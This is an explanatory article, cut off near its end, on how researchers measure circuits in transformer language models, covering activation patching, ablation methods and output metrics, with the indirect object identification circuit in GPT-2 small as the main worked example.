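# Choosing, adapting and checking metrics for circuits in neural networks

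## What is a circuit, and what is being measured when one is claimed?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Their evidence is usually a score. To get it, they alter the network's internal computations, calculate a number from its output, and compare that number with the one from the unaltered network. The meaning of the score depends on how they do each of these steps.

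### The network as a graph

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

On the way from input to output the model holds a long list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Attention heads move information between positions: a head gives a weight to each position it can see (it "attends" to some more than others) and brings in a transformed mixture of what stands there. MLP layers, short for multi-layer perceptrons, work on each position separately and transform what the stream already holds. Since every part only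 adds, the stream at any depth is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, write it out, leaving aside a rescaling step, as:

stream after layer *n* = initial token values + all attention and MLP outputs up to layer *n*

Because of this sum, researchers can reasonably ask what a single head contributed. They can also draw the network as a graph, with the heads and MLP layers (the components) as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds a later one. A circuit is then a subgraph made up of some of the components and some of the edges.

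Definitions of a circuit vary in strength. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software toolkit, defines a circuit as the small mechanism the model actually uses, with the rest of the network largely irrelevant to the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. It adds that this definition depends on the method, because a different way of drawing the graph, choosing the edges or measuring success will yield a different circuit. A subgraph can meet the weaker definition without meeting the stronger one, and much of the trouble with circuit scores comes from confusing the two.

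The behaviour also needs a definition. In most circuit research it is a task, which *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) divides into a set of prompts, a rule that determines the right answer to each, and a measure of success. Researchers choose all three before looking inside the model.

### Activation patching and ablation

The basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers a component puts out on a given prompt. The experiment needs a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, a near copy changed so that the right answer differs or disappears. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one, and run the model three times:

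1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum prompt and they record its output.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but they overwrite one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run.

If the patched model now leans towards "Paris", the component carries something that matters for telling the two landmarks apart. To say how far it leans, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", scaled by the distance between the two unpatched runs:

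patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is then 3/6, or 0.5, so patching this one component restores half of the logit difference lost to the corruption. Repeating the patched run for each head in the model shows which heads matter.

The map shows only what differs between the two prompts. A component that represents "the answer should be a city" behaves the same way for both landmarks, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model relies heavily on it.

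The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the procedure above denoising, since it puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break it. They warn that the two are not symmetric. If a component C gives the right answer only when A and B both supply their part, restoring just one of them does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Denoising therefore misses A and B, while noising finds them because corrupting either one breaks the answer. If A or B would be enough alone, noising misses them and denoising finds them. Real transformers contain both arrangements.

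Ablation is the related practice of replacing an activation to remove what it carries. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later components may rely on its usual, non-zero level. Mean ablation substitutes the average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation substitutes the value from another prompt, usually a corrupted one, which makes it the same operation as noising. To run a circuit "alone", researchers give the model a clean prompt, ablate the components or edges outside the circuit, and see what the rest can still do.

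### The standard example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presented a circuit in GPT-2 small that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) described as the most studied in a language model. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

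Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

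For corrupted prompts, they kept the templates but used three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences are still grammatical, but no name repeats, so no answer is correct. They used these sentences to get both the replacement values for patching and the averages for mean ablation. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have removed too little, because a name always repeats in those sentences and the averages would have preserved that fact, which the model needs. They also averaged within each template so that the grammatical role of each position stayed constant.

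Other corruptions isolate different parts of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that changing the second "John" to "Mary" only changes who receives the drink. Patching between those two sentences traces the identity and position of the indirect object, but does not show which components detect that a name is repeated.

The proposed algorithm finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the remaining name. Wang and colleagues attributed it to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

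| Class | Number of heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | attend from the second mention of the subject to the first, and signal the repetition |
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | copy information about the subject's name to the token after it |
| Induction Heads | 4 | signal the same repetition by another route, with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the subject ("S") |
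| Name Mover Heads | 3 | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | push down the names they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | take on the copying when the Name Mover Heads are ablated |

Some of these roles have stronger evidence than others. Three of the heads in the Duplicate Token and Induction rows have blurred attention patterns and were included mainly because of their effect on the S-Inhibition Heads. The paper offers only a guess about the purpose of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which is that they may help the model hedge and so reduce the training loss from its mistakes.

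The circuit includes 1.1% of the attention heads' activity, counting each head at each token position separately. It completes "the bulk of this task", keeping 87% of the full model's average logit difference. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes it as the most detailed reverse-engineering of a complete behaviour in a language model known to its authors at the time, but also reports that it failed the hardest of the paper's own tests. The tests of the circuit never ablated the MLP layers, so the 87% was achieved with 26 heads plus every MLP layer in the network. In side experiments, removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

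### Looking for a circuit and testing one

Heimersheim and Nanda separate two uses of these experiments. In exploratory work, researchers look for an unknown circuit by patching components one at a time across the model. They prefer prompt pairs that differ in one narrow respect, so that each result suggests what a component tracks. In confirmatory work, they test a circuit they have already proposed. They replace many activations at once, typically everything outside the circuit, with activations from prompts that vary everything specified in the hypothesis, and check whether the behaviour persists. Programs can also automate the search, scoring or removing edges until a small subgraph is left.

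In practice, explaining a circuit and testing the explanation overlap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence: researchers define a task, divide the network into components, find the relevant subgraph, then repeatedly guess what each part does and design experiments to check their guesses until they are satisfied. Published papers usually present only the final description and a final validation, so readers can seldom tell how many guesses failed or whether the validation was independent of the guesses that succeeded.

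The IOI study is more open than most, but it still used the same metric and the same kind of sentences to find its circuit and to test it. The search started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching, a finer form of activation patching that alters only what one component passes to a chosen later one. At each step, the study looked for heads that changed the average logit difference when their values were replaced with values from the three-name sentences. To test the finished circuit, it ablated the other heads with averages from three-name sentences and measured the average logit difference again. The circuit could have failed this test, since nothing guaranteed that its 26 heads would suffice together. But if the search overlooked a component because this metric and these sentences could not reveal it, the test was unlikely to show that it was missing.

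### Three layers of choice

Every circuit score depends on an output metric, an intervention, and a rule that turns the results into a verdict. Researchers can change any of these without changing the circuit.

The output metric is the number researchers compute from the model's output. GPT-2 small looks almost perfect at IOI when scored by which of the two names has the higher logit, but middling when scored by the probability of the right name. Both figures are correct. The logit difference compares the two names and ignores every other token, so it suits a claim about choosing between names but not one about predicting that a name comes next.

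The intervention covers what the researchers replace and what they put in its place. Miller and colleagues identify six decisions involved, including whether to replace a whole component or a single edge, where the new value comes from, and at which token positions to act. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six decisions the same way. A score reported without its intervention is therefore hard to compare with any other.

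The verdict rule, the least visible of the three, sets how results from many prompts are combined into one score, what that score is compared with, and how high it must be to support the claim that a circuit has been found. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2026 how much this rule can affect the conclusion. They took the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, kept mean ablation, and scored the circuit on a scale from 0 for a fully ablated baseline to 1 for the intact model. It scored 0.956 on average logit difference. They then measured how often the circuit picks the same name as the model, separating the sentences the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, where the circuit mostly gave the correct name.

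This barely affects an average, because the model errs on fewer than one IOI sentence in a hundred. Whether it counts against the circuit depends on the claim. The circuit is still a good account of how the model can solve the task, but it is an incomplete account of what the model does on these sentences. At least part of what is missing lies in other attention heads. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 further combinations of head and position, agreement on errors in fresh sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points.

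A metric score also doesn't identify a mechanism by itself, whatever threshold it passes. In *Position*, a paper arguing for stricter reporting, Lin and Liu (2026) distinguish what changed under an intervention from the reason that change identifies this mechanism and no other. For activation patching, the reason has to include the assumptions that the chosen components cover all the causal routes to the behaviour, that patching does not activate a dormant route, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Ablation in the IOI circuit is known to violate the second assumption. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which on its own would suggest that those heads hardly matter. The drop was small because the Backup Name Mover Heads took over the copying.

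## Which number should be read from the model's output?

A patched run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 numbers in GPT-2 small. Researchers have to reduce these to one number before they can rank components or score a circuit. Five reductions are common, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same run.

### Five metrics on one example

Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary. The first is the right answer and the second is the wrong answer chosen for comparison. The model gives the three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a patch changes these to 4, 3 and 0. In the table, z(t) is the logit of token t, P(t) is its probability, and Z is the sum of exp(z) over all tokens.

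| Metric | Formula | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(right) − z(wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | P(right) = exp(z(right)) / Z | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Log probability | log P(right) = z(right) − log Z | −0.41 | −0.33 |
| Rank | place of the right answer when tokens are sorted by logit | 1st | 1st |
| KL divergence from the original output | sum over all tokens of P_before(t) × log(P_before(t) / P_after(t)) | 0 | 0.10 nats |

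Accuracy, a common rank-based metric, is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm.

The patch added 2 to the logits of both candidate answers, so the difference between them did not change. Their probabilities rose as the third token's probability fell from 0.09 to 0.01. Most of the KL divergence comes from that third token, but the logit difference does not capture the change.

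In a patching experiment, researchers compare the patched run with the corrupted run. For probability, the effect is P(right) in the patched run minus P(right) in the corrupted run. For KL divergence, it is the corrupted run's divergence from the clean output minus the patched run's. Researchers usually scale the logit difference as described earlier, with 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for full restoration, though a patch can land outside that range. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this scaled logit difference as standard practice. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models, averages the logit differences over all its prompts before dividing. If it divided for each prompt separately, a single prompt on which the two unpatched runs barely differ would have a tiny denominator and could dominate the average.

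### How much the metric changes what patching finds

Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic test of these choices in 2023. They used five tasks:

- factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with further runs in GPT-2 large and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J
- IOI in GPT-2 small
- "greater-than" in GPT-2 small, where a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" should end in a later year
- completing the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs
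- arithmetic in GPT-J

Zhang and Nanda varied the corruption as well as the metric. Token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair. Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the key tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. Meng and colleagues introduced the noise method in 2022 to locate facts in a model. It doesn't need a matched prompt, but without one there is no natural wrong answer to compare with the right one. Zhang and Nanda therefore used the wrong answer from the replacement prompt to compute logit differences under noise.

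For IOI they patched each of the model's 144 heads in turn and averaged the effect over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. They did this once corrupting the second mention of the subject, and once corrupting the first mention and the indirect object. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position in the layer, both from zero.

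| Corruption and metric | Second subject corrupted: heads that help | Heads that harm | First subject and indirect object corrupted: heads that help | Heads that harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement, probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | none |
| Replacement, KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
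| Noise, logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Noise, KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the Name Mover Heads of the published circuit, and 10.7 and 11.10 are its Negative Name Mover Heads. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are S-Inhibition Heads, 5.5 is an Induction Head, and 3.0 and 0.10 are Duplicate Token Heads.

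With token replacement at the second subject, all three metrics identified the same five helpful heads and differed only over one harmful head. The choice of which tokens to corrupt mattered more, because no output metric can detect a component that does the same job in both prompts. Corrupting the second subject made all the metrics miss two of the three Name Mover Heads, and corrupting the other two names made them miss every S-Inhibition Head.

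Logit difference is better than probability at detecting heads that harm the answer. It found both Negative Name Mover Heads in all four experiments, while probability found both only once. Zhang and Nanda attribute this to the fact that probability cannot fall below zero. With the second subject replaced, the corrupted model gives the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so patching in a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the detection threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. A harmful head must therefore lower the answer's probability almost to zero to be detected, and head 11.10, at −0.022, fell short. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and probability found neither harmful head. Logit difference still found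 both, because logits have no lower bound.

KL divergence was worse at finding harmful heads than its reputation suggests. It found both harmful heads when the second subject was corrupted, but neither when the other names were corrupted. In the greater-than task, however, it found a harmful head, 10.7, that logit difference missed.

In factual recall, the choice of metric changed which subject tokens appeared most important. Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at every position. They divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 under probability and 1.22 under logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and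 0.77. The last token therefore had the larger effect in every case except noise with logit difference, where the middle tokens did. In GPT-J, they also found that the last token's relative effect was larger under probability than under logit difference.

### What the noise did

The corruption experiments also explain some oddities in the table. With noise, patching the MLP layers at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. With token replacement, that peak hardly stood out on any metric used. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper, and for multiplication the two methods nearly matched.

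Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it met in training, which disrupts the mechanism under study as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from IOI, where the Name Mover Heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object in clean sentences. After token replacement, these heads behave the same way with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values brings back the whole scaled logit difference under replacement (1.04) but only half of it under noise (0.49). Head 0.10 appears harmful in two of the noise rows, although Wang and colleagues had found it helpful, and its usual attention to the first mention of the name largely disappears under noise. Zhang and Nanda acknowledge that this evidence is tentative, but it is enough reason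 to doubt a surprising head that is found only under noise.

They also tested patching a window of adjacent layers together, a practice from the factual-recall literature. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers individually. A high peak from a window may therefore reflect layers working jointly, and it cannot be attributed to any one of them.

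The study recommends replacing tokens where possible, varying which tokens are replaced, patching single layers first, and using logit difference rather than probability, with KL divergence as a reasonable alternative. It covers only denoising, in models of up to six billion parameters.

### The case for logit difference, and its pitfalls

Heimersheim and Nanda argued in 2024 that logits are the natural unit for a transformer. The model computes its logits from the final residual stream by a nearly linear step, and since that stream is a sum, each component adds its own amount to the logit difference. Suppose a head always lowers the logit of any name that has appeared twice by 1. If "John" has appeared twice and "Mary" once, the head adds 1 to the difference between "Mary" and "John" whatever the other heads do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on what that probability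 was before. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty.

Logit difference also cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally, and it shows partial effects that leave the top answer unchanged. The argument for it has two acknowledged limits. The rescaling before the output is not quite linear, and some components respond to the logit difference already in the residual stream.

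They illustrate the contrast by patching GPT-2 medium one layer at a time on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference produces a large jump in probability. Log probability flattens out after that layer because it has little room to grow once the right answer is the most likely one, even though the logit difference can keep rising. The rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15 and stays flat elsewhere, so someone looking only at rank would attribute to one layer an effect that many layers contributed to.

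Other metrics have different limitations. Probability and log probability both rise when a component boosts every name, and also when it only lowers the logits of competing answers. The right answer's logit on its own has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities.

Logit difference also has a serious pitfall, because it can give a positive score to a patch that damages the model. A corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so anything that scrambles its output shrinks that preference. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the logit difference was 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A patch that made every logit equal would bring it to 0, for an effect of 2/6. This would look as if a third of the behaviour had returned, even though the output no longer contained any information about the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend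 looking at the two answers separately and checking that the right one went up.

They generally advise computing many metrics, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where the metrics disagree. They think the choice matters less when researchers are confirming a finished circuit, because all metrics should then agree. That seems too hopeful, because in Zhang, Geng and colleagues' test the published IOI circuit kept nearly all of the average logit difference but failed to match the model on most of its errors.

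Harmful components make confirmation harder still. A circuit that leaves them out can equal or exceed the full model's logit difference even when it is missing half of the helpful components. Partly for this reason, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose KL divergence for their automated search after seeing a subgraph's logit difference range from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run. KL divergence counts a deviation in either direction as a loss, but it also counts every other change in the output, including those unrelated to the task.

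KL divergence is also prone to numerical error. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for the small model Pythia-160M, because the computer rounded some tokens' probabilities down to exactly zero. Very small values are unreliable as well. When two outputs are nearly identical, KL divergence shrinks with the square of the difference between them, but the usual formula adds and subtracts much larger terms, whose rounding error can exceed the result. Removing a single edge often barely changes the output, so edge scores are likely to have this problem. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found that such errors affected 19–59% of edge scores in GPT-2 circuits. The usual fix, setting negative values to zero, leaves the positive errors in place. Yang and colleagues' rewritten formulas, including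 one that works directly from the logits, nearly eliminated the errors.

### When the metrics agree

Several recent comparisons found little difference between metrics. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how instruction-tuned models follow instructions such as writing everything in capitals. They averaged the difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction to get a direction. Their main metric measures how closely the model's internal state matches that direction after a patch. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis for the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, using KL divergence over the whole output instead. The two metrics produced almost identical maps of important components, and the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were largely the same.

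This is good evidence that the strongest components did not depend on the choice of metric, since one metric was measured in the middle of the network and the other at its output. But it covers only one model and one task. Because writing in capitals changes the probabilities of many tokens at once, KL divergence may track that instruction better than it would track a choice between two names.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case whether it refuses a request. A logit difference between two tokens might miss part of such a vector's effect, so the study checked it against a "directional" KL divergence:

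directional KL = KL(P₁ ‖ P_patched) − KL(P₂ ‖ P_patched)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the outputs of the two unpatched runs. The results differed only marginally. Some of that agreement follows from the algebra. When the formula is expanded, the normalising term log Z cancels, and what remains, apart from a constant, is

sum over all tokens of (P₂(t) − P₁(t)) × z_patched(t)

This is a logit difference taken over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by how much its probability differs between the two runs. If each run puts nearly all its probability on one token, it becomes the ordinary logit difference. The check therefore shows that the chosen pair of tokens represented the wider output well, but it doesn't test the result with an independent kind of metric.

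The variance study also used KL divergence where it could, and found no qualitative difference from the results with logit or probability differences. These findings conflict less with the 2023 table than they might seem to. In that table, all three metrics found the same helpful heads when token replacement changed the second subject, although probability missed two of the three Name Mover Heads when the replacement changed the other two names. The metrics also disagreed about harmful heads and about how much each position contributed, but comparing top-ranked components is a poor way to detect either disagreement.

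### Matching the metric to the claim

Scaled logit difference, reported alongside the two separate logits, is the best default for a claim about how a model chooses between two specified answers. It is especially useful in exploratory patching, where researchers want to see small contributions and find components that work against the answer.

Some tasks have more than one wrong answer. For the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda subtracted the summed logits of the earlier years from those of the later years. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used four-option questions and compared the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four options. This comparison can reveal components that help by lowering the logits of wrong options, whichever options those are. The study also recorded whether a patch moved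 the right answer into first place.

Probability measures how often the model would produce a token if it sampled from its output. It is a poor guide to which components matter, particularly when it is near zero in the corrupted run. Log probability is better for measuring changes among unlikely tokens, and it suits claims about how well the model predicts the right answer against everything else in the vocabulary. Accuracy is best used at the end of an investigation, to test the claim that a finished circuit can do the task.

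KL divergence fits the stronger claim that a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior, including its uncertainty and mistakes. *IBCircuit* (2026), which presents a circuit-finding method, scored circuits for the greater-than task both by the probability they gave to later years and by KL divergence. When very few components were left, the circuits from every method it compared had outputs far from the full model's. A circuit of that size might still support the claim that it gives later years more probability, but not the claim that it behaves like GPT-2 on those sentences.

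## How does the method of switching off the rest of the network change the score?

Wang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference when everything else is ablated in one particular way. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with the same metric but varied the ablation, and some alternatives gave scores above 100% or below 0%. They argue that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have included different edges.

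### Six choices

The table lists the six choices and shows what researchers chose in three earlier studies: Wang and colleagues' IOI test, Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall, and Conmy and colleagues' automated search.

| Choice | Options | IOI test | Factual recall | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | heads | layers | heads and MLPs |
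| Component type | node, edge, branch | node | node | edge |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, value from another prompt, noise | mean | value from the clean prompt | value from the corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | all, or only specified ones | specified | specified | all |
| Direction | destroy the clean signal, or restore it | destroy | restore | destroy |
| Set | the circuit, or its complement (everything outside it) | complement | circuit | complement |

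Ablating a node changes the input to every later component, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one. A branch is a complete path from the model's input to its output. Branches allow the most precise tests, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

No two of the seven studies compared made all six choices the same way, but some came close. The study that proposed the greater-than circuit differs from the automated search only in component type, because it replaced longer paths while the search replaced single edges.

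The last two choices combine into four tests. Ablating the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and ablating the complement should leave it intact. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back, and restoring the complement should not. Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough by itself, but ablating the complement is stricter. Restoring the circuit also sends its clean activations to later components outside it, which can then help produce the answer. Ablating the complement prevents those components from helping.

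### The IOI circuit under other ablations

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, at particular token positions. Their test ablated whole heads, replacing their outputs with averages over about seven three-name sentences per template. This left every connection among the circuit's heads intact, including those not in the proposed circuit.

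When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, scores rose substantially. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at the specified positions, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. They found this concerning because edge ablation at specified positions best matches the published hypothesis. Cutting edges may have raised the score by weakening the heads that work against the answer, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

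They also changed the following:

- **Replacement value.** Values from individual three-name sentences gave lower scores than averages over 100 of them. The difference was statistically clear for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- **Token positions.** Ablating at every position, rather than only where the circuit's description called for it, consistently lowered the score.
- **Order of the names.** The circuit scored higher on sentences that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than on those that name the indirect object first.
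- **Size of the averaging set.** The score rose steadily as they averaged over more three-name sentences. A likely reason is that an average over a few sentences still carries traces of particular names, which pull the output towards wrong answers.

The scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt under a single method. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used resample ablation and KL divergence to search for the prompts on which a circuit's output was furthest from the full model's. It found that the IOI and docstring circuits failed to match the model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

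### The order of averaging

Some of those extreme percentages come from arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. There are two ways to turn these into one score:

ratio of means = ((3 + 1) / 2) / ((4 + 0.5) / 2) = 2 / 2.25 = 89%

mean of ratios = (3/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each prompt first, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher.

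The ratio of means is an average of the individual ratios, weighted by the full model's logit difference on each prompt. Here the first prompt gets eight times the weight of the second. The mean of ratios gives every prompt equal weight, so it has the small-denominator problem described earlier. If the logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 for the full model and 1 for the circuit, that prompt scores 10,000%.

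This makes the ratio of means the safer summary, but it can still hide large errors. If the model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 8 and 0, both methods give 100%, although the circuit is off by 4 on each prompt. Reporting the spread alongside the average would reveal these errors.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still averages before dividing, but it also subtracts the fully ablated model's score from the numerator and denominator. This excludes what the model can do without any of its components from the circuit's score. In the example above, if the fully ablated model still had an average logit difference of 1, the circuit's score would drop from 89% to (2 − 1) / (2.25 − 1), or 80%.

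### When the replacement value decides the result

The sports-players circuit, which Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the most extreme case in Miller and colleagues' study. Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, completes prompts such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of". The score is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the correct sport above the other two, out of football, baseball and basketball. Resample ablation of everything outside the circuit reduced the score to 0%, far below the result with mean ablation.

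The two methods also give different baseline scores when the whole model is ablated. In a test by Miller and colleagues, the model scored about 33% under mean ablation, as it would by guessing among three sports. It scored 0% under resampling, because the replacement values always came from a player of a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer.

A made-up example shows how this can give a low score to a circuit that does useful work. Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the logit for "football" and the rest of the network normally adds another 3. Under mean ablation, the rest of the network adds equally to every sport, so football wins by 2. If the replacement values come from a baseball player's prompt, the rest adds 3 to "baseball", which wins by 1. The circuit therefore has to outweigh the rest of the network under resampling, but only has to favour the right answer under mean ablation.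 Miller and colleagues don't treat the score of zero as a refutation, because Nanda and colleagues were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the full circuit.

Mean and resample ablation can differ even without such a bias. Mean ablation feeds the average activation into the later layers, while resampling over many prompts and averaging the results gives the average output. These are equal only if the later computation is linear. Suppose a later component sets negative values to 0, and the ablated activation is −2 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. The component then outputs 0 under mean ablation, but an average of 1 under resampling, because it outputs 0 for half the prompts and 2 for the rest.

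The docstring circuit completes a Python function's documentation in a four-layer model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. It scored low when restricted to its published token positions, which suggests that it also performs significant computation at other positions.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds the same sensitivity in newer models. It presents a way to train a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. The paper used corrupted-prompt values throughout, with mean ablation as an additional check. Docstring circuits of 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and 512 edges in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 under mean ablation, but one of 512 edges in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after a change of method generally included most of the network, so the sensitivity seems to grow with the number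 of ablated edges.

Changing the method can also remove a scientific finding. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs used to extract them, which could mean that the model has specialised circuits for different inputs. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. They conclude that the advantage depended on the resampled values and did not reflect real specialisation. The score also depended greatly on whether whole components or edges were ablated. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zero-ablating whole source components left 35–90% accuracy, while zero-ablating edges left at most 0.5%.

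The choice of replacement value does not always change the score. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible reduced accuracy on these off-by-one sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt. This experiment removed only selected heads and left the rest of the network running, which may explain why the replacement value mattered so little.

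### A model with a known algorithm

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which ablation gives the right answer. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into weights that carry it out exactly.

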